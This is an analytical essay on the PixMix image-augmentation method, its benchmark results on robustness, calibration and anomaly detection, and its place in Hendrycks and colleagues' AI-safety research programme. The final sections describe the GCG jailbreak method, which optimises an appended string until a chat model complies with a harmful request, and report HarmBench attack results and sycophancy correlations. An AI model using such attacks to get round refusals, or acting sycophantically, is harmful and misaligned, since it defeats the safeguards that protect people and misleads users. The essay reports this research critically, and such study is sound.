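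The appendix includes methods that do better than PixMix on corruptions and consistency. One of them, EDSR, distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with noisy settings. Its mCE was 65.4% and its mFR 44.6%, both lower than PixMix's. But its AUROC for anomaly detection was 71.7%, eight points below the baseline, which is the kind of trade-off PixMix was meant to avoid.

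Adversarial training did far better on consistency. The version that limits the overall size of the change to a picture, rather than the change to each pixel, had an mFR of 29.2%, compared with 51.1% for PixMix. Its clean error was 37.2%. Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that PixMix gives the steadiest predictions when the two noise perturbations are excluded cannot be right. The adversarially trained network averages about 30% on the other eight perturbations. For PixMix to match that and still average 51.1% over all ten, its predictions would have to change on noisy pictures more than twice as often as the baseline's.

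The anomaly detection average combines very different tests, so these results need the most careful reading. The paper gives a full breakdown for one experiment, in which Hendrycks and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, and trained it for another 10 epochs with either PixMix or Outlier Exposure. The table gives AUROC in per cent.

| Anomalies | Baseline | PixMix | Outlier Exposure |
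|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Rademacher noise (two pixel values) | 47.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 | 91.4 |
| House numbers | 96.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet photographs | 63.0 | 71.5 | 86.5 |
| Other kinds of scene | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Average | 64.2 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

Averaged over all the test sets, PixMix nearly matches Outlier Exposure, but about 84% of its gain comes from noise and blobs, which it detects perfectly. On the other four sets it averages 78.4%, compared with 71.9% for the baseline and 85.3% for Outlier Exposure, so it closes only about half the gap. It hardly helps with unfamiliar kinds of scene, which are probably the most realistic anomalies for a scene classifier. Detecting pure noise has some use, for instance when a sensor breaks, but it is much easier than noticing an unfamiliar kind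 of object or place.

### The OpenOOD benchmarks

*OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested PixMix on harder anomalies, as part of a comparison of 35 methods under common training settings. Hendrycks was a co-author, so the comparison is not fully independent. The paper divided anomalies into "near" ones, which look like the training pictures but belong to other classes, and "far" ones, which also differ in style. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a small photograph of an apple is a near anomaly and a handwritten digit is a far one.

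PixMix had the highest AUROC of any method for near anomalies on CIFAR-10, at 93.1%. The same kind of network with standard training and the maximum softmax detector scored 86.9%. On CIFAR-100, PixMix scored 79.6% for near anomalies and standard training scored 80.1%, but PixMix did much better on far anomalies (85.5% against 77.6%). Yang and colleagues also held back some classes during training and used them as the anomalies. PixMix again scored highest on CIFAR-10, with six known classes, but on CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes, it scored 78.0%, three points below standard training. They ran each method only once, so differences of half a point mean little. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 77.1% with or without PixMix.

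PixMix also beat Outlier Exposure easily in this benchmark, but the comparison was unfair. The outliers that Yang and colleagues used for training included pictures of the known classes, so Outlier Exposure trained the classifier to give uncertain predictions for images it should have recognised. For the next version of the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed the training outliers that overlapped with the other datasets. With the cleaned data, Outlier Exposure reached 94.8% on near anomalies for CIFAR-10.

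*OpenOOD v1.5* also tested PixMix on large-scale anomaly detection. The near anomalies for ImageNet were photographs of classes outside the usual 1,000, including nearly 6,000 that researchers picked by hand. The far anomalies were textures, photographs of plants, and varied web images, with no noise or blobs.

Zhang and colleagues combined each training method with several detectors. Besides the maximum softmax probability, they used ReAct, which caps unusually strong activity inside the network, and ASH, which removes part of that activity and rescales the rest. Each cell gives the AUROC, in per cent, for near and then far anomalies.

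| Training on ImageNet | Maximum softmax | ReAct | ASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.02 / 85.23 | 77.38 / 93.67 | 78.17 / 95.74 |
| AugMix | 77.49 / 86.67 | 79.94 / 93.70 | 82.16 / 96.05 |
| PixMix | 76.86 / 85.63 | 79.12 / 91.59 | 78.92 / 92.17 |

With the simplest detector, PixMix gains less than one point on either kind of anomaly. The original paper reported a gain of six points on ImageNet, and a likely reason for the difference is that the later test has no noise or blobs. AugMix beats PixMix in all six comparisons, which reverses their order in the original paper.

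The choice of detector matters more than the choice of augmentation. Switching from the softmax score to ASH raised the standard network's far AUROC by more than ten points. Adding PixMix then lowered it by 3.6 points. This loss may not be general, because on the 200-class version of the test PixMix raised the far AUROC with ASH from 93.9% to 95.0%.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that augmentation helps anomaly detection by changing which features a network learns. An ordinary network learns superficial features, such as fine patterns that happen to go with a class, and an anomaly may contain the same patterns. Varied training pictures push the network towards features that belong to the class itself, so it responds less to anomalies. This would explain the puzzle that Hendrycks and colleagues raised, although Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

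They also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which suits the aims of PixMix especially well because a detector should flag an unknown animal but not a blurred dog if the network knows dogs. They added corrupted photographs, artistic renditions and newly collected photographs to the normal pictures. With the softmax detector, the near AUROC of the standard network fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. PixMix raised it to 62.5% and AugMix to 63.1%. PixMix also improved classification accuracy on the enlarged set of normal pictures, from 54.4% to 57.3%. With two more elaborate detectors, PixMix made far detection worse, in one case by more than 13 points. Robustness and anomaly detection are therefore still hard to improve together, even with an augmentation designed for both.

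### Fifty-six versions of one network

In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied how a network's training affects anomaly detectors. They collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but in different ways, and ran 21 detectors on each. The eight sets of anomalies included unfamiliar objects, handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

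Their results support the claim about calibration. The PixMix network trained for 90 epochs had a calibration error of 1.49%, compared with 3.62% for the original ResNet-50. Mixup, which had looked good on CIFAR-100, had an error of 20.4%. These figures are the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary test pictures, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues emphasised the root-mean-square gap on corrupted ones, so PixMix improved calibration on both measures.

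They found no comparable gain in anomaly detection. For one score, they set a detector's threshold so that it classified 95% of one group of pictures correctly, then measured its error rate on the other group. The average error rate was 42.1% for the original network, 44.6% for PixMix and 40.8% for AugMix. These differences are small compared with the spread of more than 25 points around each average. A second PixMix network, trained for 180 epochs, had better clean accuracy (78.2% against 77.4%) but a slightly higher detection error rate (46.5%).

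This fits the main finding of Krumpl and colleagues. More accurate networks tended to be better at detection up to the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, but beyond that point the relationship was weakly negative. The particular pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. ASH and ReAct worked at or near their best on the original network, probably because their designers developed them on networks of that kind. Detectors that rely on distances or statistical summaries of the network's features held up better when the training changed.

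A single AUROC cannot show whether PixMix improves anomaly detection, because PixMix might help one detector and hurt another, as it did in *OpenOOD v1.5*. The original experiments could not have revealed this because they used only one anomaly score per network.

### A newer rival without a direct comparison

Islam and colleagues argue that earlier fractal methods, including PixMix, make networks less robust. The results above contradict this, at least for corruptions. Their main experiments compare $S^2$-FracMix with nine other mixing methods, from Mixup to the recent AdAutoMix, but not with PixMix.

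Islam and colleagues' corruption test allows a rough comparison with PixMix, since both teams tested CutMix on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. CutMix had an error of 53.3% in their experiment and 51.5% in the PixMix paper, so the two set-ups were about equally hard. $S^2$-FracMix's error was 7 points lower than CutMix's, while PixMix's was 21 points lower. The networks and training schedules differed, but the gap is large enough that $S^2$-FracMix is unlikely to be better than PixMix on corruptions.

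Its strength is clean accuracy. It reached 82.7% on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, compared with 78.0% for standard training. The two teams used different tests for attacks and calibration, so those results can't be compared. Islam and colleagues also tested their objection to covering whole pictures with fractals. On a collection of car photographs, their method scored 92.8% with fractals only in the prominent regions and 92.3% with fractals everywhere, so any damage from covering the whole picture was slight.

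### Corruption tests and web-scale models

The PixMix results come from networks trained only on CIFAR or ImageNet. ImageNet-C is a suitable test for such networks because its corruptions are mostly absent from their training data. Newer models such as CLIP are trained on enormous collections of web pictures, which must include many that are blurred, foggy or heavily compressed. A low mCE for such a model may reflect training on similar corruptions, and so may be weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

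Such models are also an alternative to PixMix. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP and DINOv2, a model that learned from unlabelled pictures, with an ImageNet classifier of the same design. DINOv2 was more accurate than the ImageNet classifier and better at every kind of anomaly detection they tested. CLIP was clearly better on far anomalies but had mixed results on near ones. Neither model was trained with PixMix, and it is unknown whether fractals would add to what they had learned from so many real pictures.

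## The research programme after PixMix, 2022 to 2026

Hendrycks and colleagues make the practical case for PixMix in the paper's short appendix on broader impacts. They argue that robustness makes machine learning more reliable where mistakes are dangerous, as in self-driving cars. Anomaly detection helps people oversee a system and lets it switch to a cautious fallback when it meets inputs its designers did not plan for. Calibration gives users better reason to trust a prediction. They also mention the danger that anomaly detectors could be used for surveillance.

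None of this concerns advanced AI. The 2021 roadmap had been similarly restrained. Hendrycks and a co-author explained in a 2022 post that the roadmap was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. The PixMix paper had the same kind of readers, so it may omit the subject for the same reason.

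### The measures as defences against catastrophe

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, made the connection openly. Mantas Mazeika was also an author of the PixMix paper. They start from a rough formula that safety engineers use for the risk from a given danger:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. A chemical company can reduce hazard by using less toxic materials, exposure by building its plant far from a town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. In AI, alignment research reduces hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness reduces vulnerability. All five PixMix measures therefore concern exposure and vulnerability. A better anomaly detector gives people earlier warning of a dangerous system but does not make the system less dangerous.

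*X-Risk Analysis* suggests that an anomaly detector might detect when an AI system has developed goals nobody gave it, or when someone is using AI to design weapons. It might also scan hospitals for new pathogens. Calibration matters for the same reason that accurate dials matter in a chemical plant. Operators who have learned to distrust the dials will ignore a real warning. On adversarial robustness, Hendrycks and Mazeika repeat the roadmap's argument about one AI system exploiting another's errors. They add that such an attacker need not keep its changes small, since there may be no person checking whether the input looks odd. The attack in the PixMix paper does not test robustness to these larger changes.

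They list twelve research problems and rate the importance of each from one to three. Adversarial robustness and anomaly detection both get three, and calibration comes under a problem called "interpretable uncertainty". Ordinary corruptions and consistency, where PixMix made some of its largest gains, have no entry of their own. The roadmap had covered them under "black swans and tail risks", but here unusual events appear only in the general description of robustness.

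Hendrycks and Mazeika also suggest measuring reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability p, its number of nines is

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, and one that works 99.99% of the time has four. Hendrycks and Mazeika want developers to keep adding nines against dangers that could end civilisation, because each one cuts the chance of disaster tenfold. Calculated from the published results on CIFAR-10, an easy dataset, PixMix raises the baseline classifier from 0.58 nines to 1.02 on corrupted images, a gain of less than half a nine, and from 0.04 to 0.09 under attack.

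### Safety without extra capability

More capable models tend to score better on many safety tests, but they can also do more damage, by accident or through misuse. Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore object to safety research that raises a safety score mainly by making models more capable. They call these gains in capability "capabilities externalities". Keeping them small is one of the three main principles of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, the series that includes Hendrycks's post.

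To follow the rule, researchers measure how much a method improves a safety score and how it affects a general capability measure, such as ImageNet accuracy. Safety should improve by more than the capability gain alone would produce. Under a stricter version of the rule, the method should barely improve capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika do not apply this rule to PixMix, but the published results are enough to do so. PixMix reduced clean error by 1.3 points on ImageNet and 1.0 point on CIFAR-100. On each dataset, another augmentation method had exactly the same clean error as PixMix, so the methods can be compared at equal accuracy. The figures are percentages, and lower is better except for AUROC.

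| Dataset and method | Clean error | mCE | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Cutout | 22.6 | 76.9 | 11.1 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet, PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 6.3 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-100, CutMix | 20.3 | 51.5 | 29.3 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100, PixMix | 20.3 | 30.5 | 8.1 | 89.3 |

PixMix is clearly ahead in both pairs, so higher accuracy cannot explain its advantage. The gap between corruption error and clean error supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-100 this gap shrank from 28.7 points to 10.2, as mCE fell by 19.5 points and clean error by only one.

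PixMix therefore passes the main test but narrowly fails the strict one. The variant that mixes in only feature visualizations passes the strict test, because on CIFAR-100 it improved all five safety measures without improving clean accuracy. PixMix also did not improve clean accuracy in the later comparisons with equal training.

A sceptic could reply that data augmentation is a standard way to make models more capable. The PixMix paper cites evidence that it can improve accuracy as much as making a model ten times larger. The paper presents its own small gain in accuracy as an advantage, because practitioners may reject methods that do worse under ideal conditions. Hendrycks and Mazeika likewise note that adversarial training lowers accuracy, which keeps most developers from using it. A safety method that leaves capability unchanged would satisfy both concerns, and PixMix comes close because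 its gain in accuracy is small.

The rule is also debatable. Robust systems are almost by definition more useful, so researchers who avoid every gain in capability may give up practical safety methods for a very small delay in AI development. The disagreement matters little for PixMix, where the gain is about one point.

### Whether image research matters for advanced AI

Hendrycks and his co-author list criticisms of each research area alongside the case for it. They repeat the roadmap's warning about work that deals only with tiny changes to images. Another criticism is that little of what researchers learn from images seems to carry over to text. An attacker can slightly change the continuous values that make up an image, but text consists of separate words. If advanced AI works mainly with language, methods for protecting image classifiers may contribute little to its safety.

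They reply that images provide the harder test. Projected gradient descent uses pixel-by-pixel calculations that make attacks on image classifiers extremely strong. Attacks on text were weaker in 2022 and often could not use such calculations. Researchers who want to prepare for powerful attackers should therefore study attacks on images.

This is a good reason to study attacks on images, but it lends little support to PixMix, which gave no protection against such attacks on ImageNet. The reply also does not cover corruptions or calibration.

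*X-Risk Analysis* has a more general defence that fits PixMix better. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend working on "microcosms", simple problems that share some important features with future ones. A realistic version of a future problem may be too hard to study with present methods, while a simple version lets researchers measure progress and discard bad ideas quickly. They also reject the demand that every project prevent a specific disaster, because accidents in complex systems usually have many indirect causes. The argument depends on the simple problem sharing the relevant features of the future one. A classifier that stays calibrated on foggy pictures shows that confidence can remain meaningful in new conditions, but it is much less clear that detecting coloured blobs has anything in common with detecting a deceptive AI system.

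Critics of anomaly detection also say that a warning about a rogue system may come too late to stop it, or that more intelligent models will spot anomalies easily without special research. Hendrycks and his co-author reply to the second objection that even a superintelligence is unlikely to notice every new danger immediately. They add that if the trend for image classifiers continued to perfect accuracy, anomaly detection would still be far from solved.

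### Comparing safety benchmarks with general ability

Arguments of this kind are hard to settle, so in *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) wanted to replace them with measurements. Hendrycks and Mazeika were co-authors, and most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that Hendrycks directs. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress. To find out which benchmarks allow this, they checked whether more capable models score better on them.

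They first gave 26 chat models a single capabilities score each, based on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They put the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Principal component analysis then found the weighting of the tests, PC₁, that best separates the models:

capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

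This single number captured about 71% of the variation in the results. For image classifiers they simply used accuracy on ImageNet.

They then calculated the Spearman correlation between capability and each safety score, which measures how similarly the two rank the models. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, zero if they are unrelated and −100% if they are reversed. They count anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The table shows the results for the safety measures closest to those used in PixMix, with every score arranged so that higher means safer.

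| Safety test | Models | Correlation with capability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RMS calibration error | Image classifiers | 15.2 |
| RMS calibration error | Chat models | 20.1 |
| Brier score | Image classifiers | 98.5 |
| Brier score | Chat models | 95.5 |
| ImageNet-A, naturally difficult photographs | Image classifiers | 97.9 |
| Projected gradient descent | Adversarially trained classifiers | −41.8 |

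Calibration shows how much the choice of score matters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's probabilities and what turned out to be true, and researchers often use it to measure calibration. Ren and colleagues split it into two parts. If c is the model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, then

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

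The first part of the Brier score is the square of the RMS calibration error, and the second mostly reflects accuracy. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. The PixMix paper used RMS calibration error, which avoids this problem, so its calibration results are hard to dismiss as a side effect of accuracy.

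The result for projected gradient descent is less informative. Most of the networks in that test were copies of a few designs, trained against attacks of different strengths. Adversarial training lowers accuracy, which probably explains much of the negative correlation, so the result is weak evidence about networks trained in other ways, such as with PixMix.

A ResNet-50 trained with PixMix was among 63 models tested on ImageNet-A, a fixed collection of real photographs that are difficult for classifiers. The models ranked in almost the same order on these photographs as on ordinary ones. Ren and colleagues think that such collections may once have measured something distinct but no longer do, whereas attacks tailored to each model still do. The same could be true of corruptions, since ImageNet-C is also a fixed collection, but they give no figure for it. They complain that researchers studying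 corruptions first used scores that controlled for capability and later moved towards scores that did not.

They also report no results for consistency. They left out anomaly detection because they thought it had no well-established benchmark, although *OpenOOD* was already two years old. The evidence elsewhere is mixed. A chart in *X-Risk Analysis* shows that more accurate ImageNet classifiers tend to be better at detecting anomalies, but the later study of 56 networks found that this holds only up to a point.

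The PixMix results would still hold if the correlation were high, because they compare networks of the same design and nearly equal accuracy. But they would be less important, since larger models would bring the same improvement without any safety research. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems to others and work on those that will remain as models grow. However, a low correlation does not prove that a test is useful, because a randomly generated score would also have one.

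About half of the safety benchmarks they examined were closely correlated with capability. These included two that Hendrycks had helped to create, ImageNet-A and ETHICS. Scores on ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. On other tests, more capable models tended to score worse. The correlation was −66.8% for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and −87.5% for a test on which knowledge useful for biological weapons counts as unsafe.

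### From images to language models

*Safetywashing* applies the same calibration formula to photographs and to multiple-choice exam questions. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration in both cases. Chat models also had an RMS calibration error 11.5% higher on average than base models, so the further training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant can make its confidence less reliable.

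The test of adversarial robustness also has a successor in language models. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a string of text to a harmful request, such as one for help with a crime. It repeatedly replaces parts of the string until the model is likely to comply, choosing replacements with the model's gradients, which measure how small changes would affect its output. Andy Zou, co-first author of the PixMix paper, led the 2023 work that introduced GCG. Ren and colleagues describe it as the direct counterpart of projected gradient descent.

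They tested GCG and two other ways of getting round a chat model's refusals on HarmBench, a set of 410 harmful or illegal requests that a team led by Mazeika had assembled. The correlations between capability and resistance to these attacks ranged from −28.4% to −42.8%, so the more capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to break. On older tests with misspelled or misleading text, however, more capable models tended to be more resistant, with correlations of up to 81.5%.

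GCG is partial evidence against the objection that research on images has no bearing on text, since it adapted the idea behind the strongest image attacks to text. This supports the decision to study attacks on images, but not PixMix as a defence. A dog in a photograph is still recognisable after a fractal is blended in, but there is no obvious way to blend something into a sentence and preserve its meaning.
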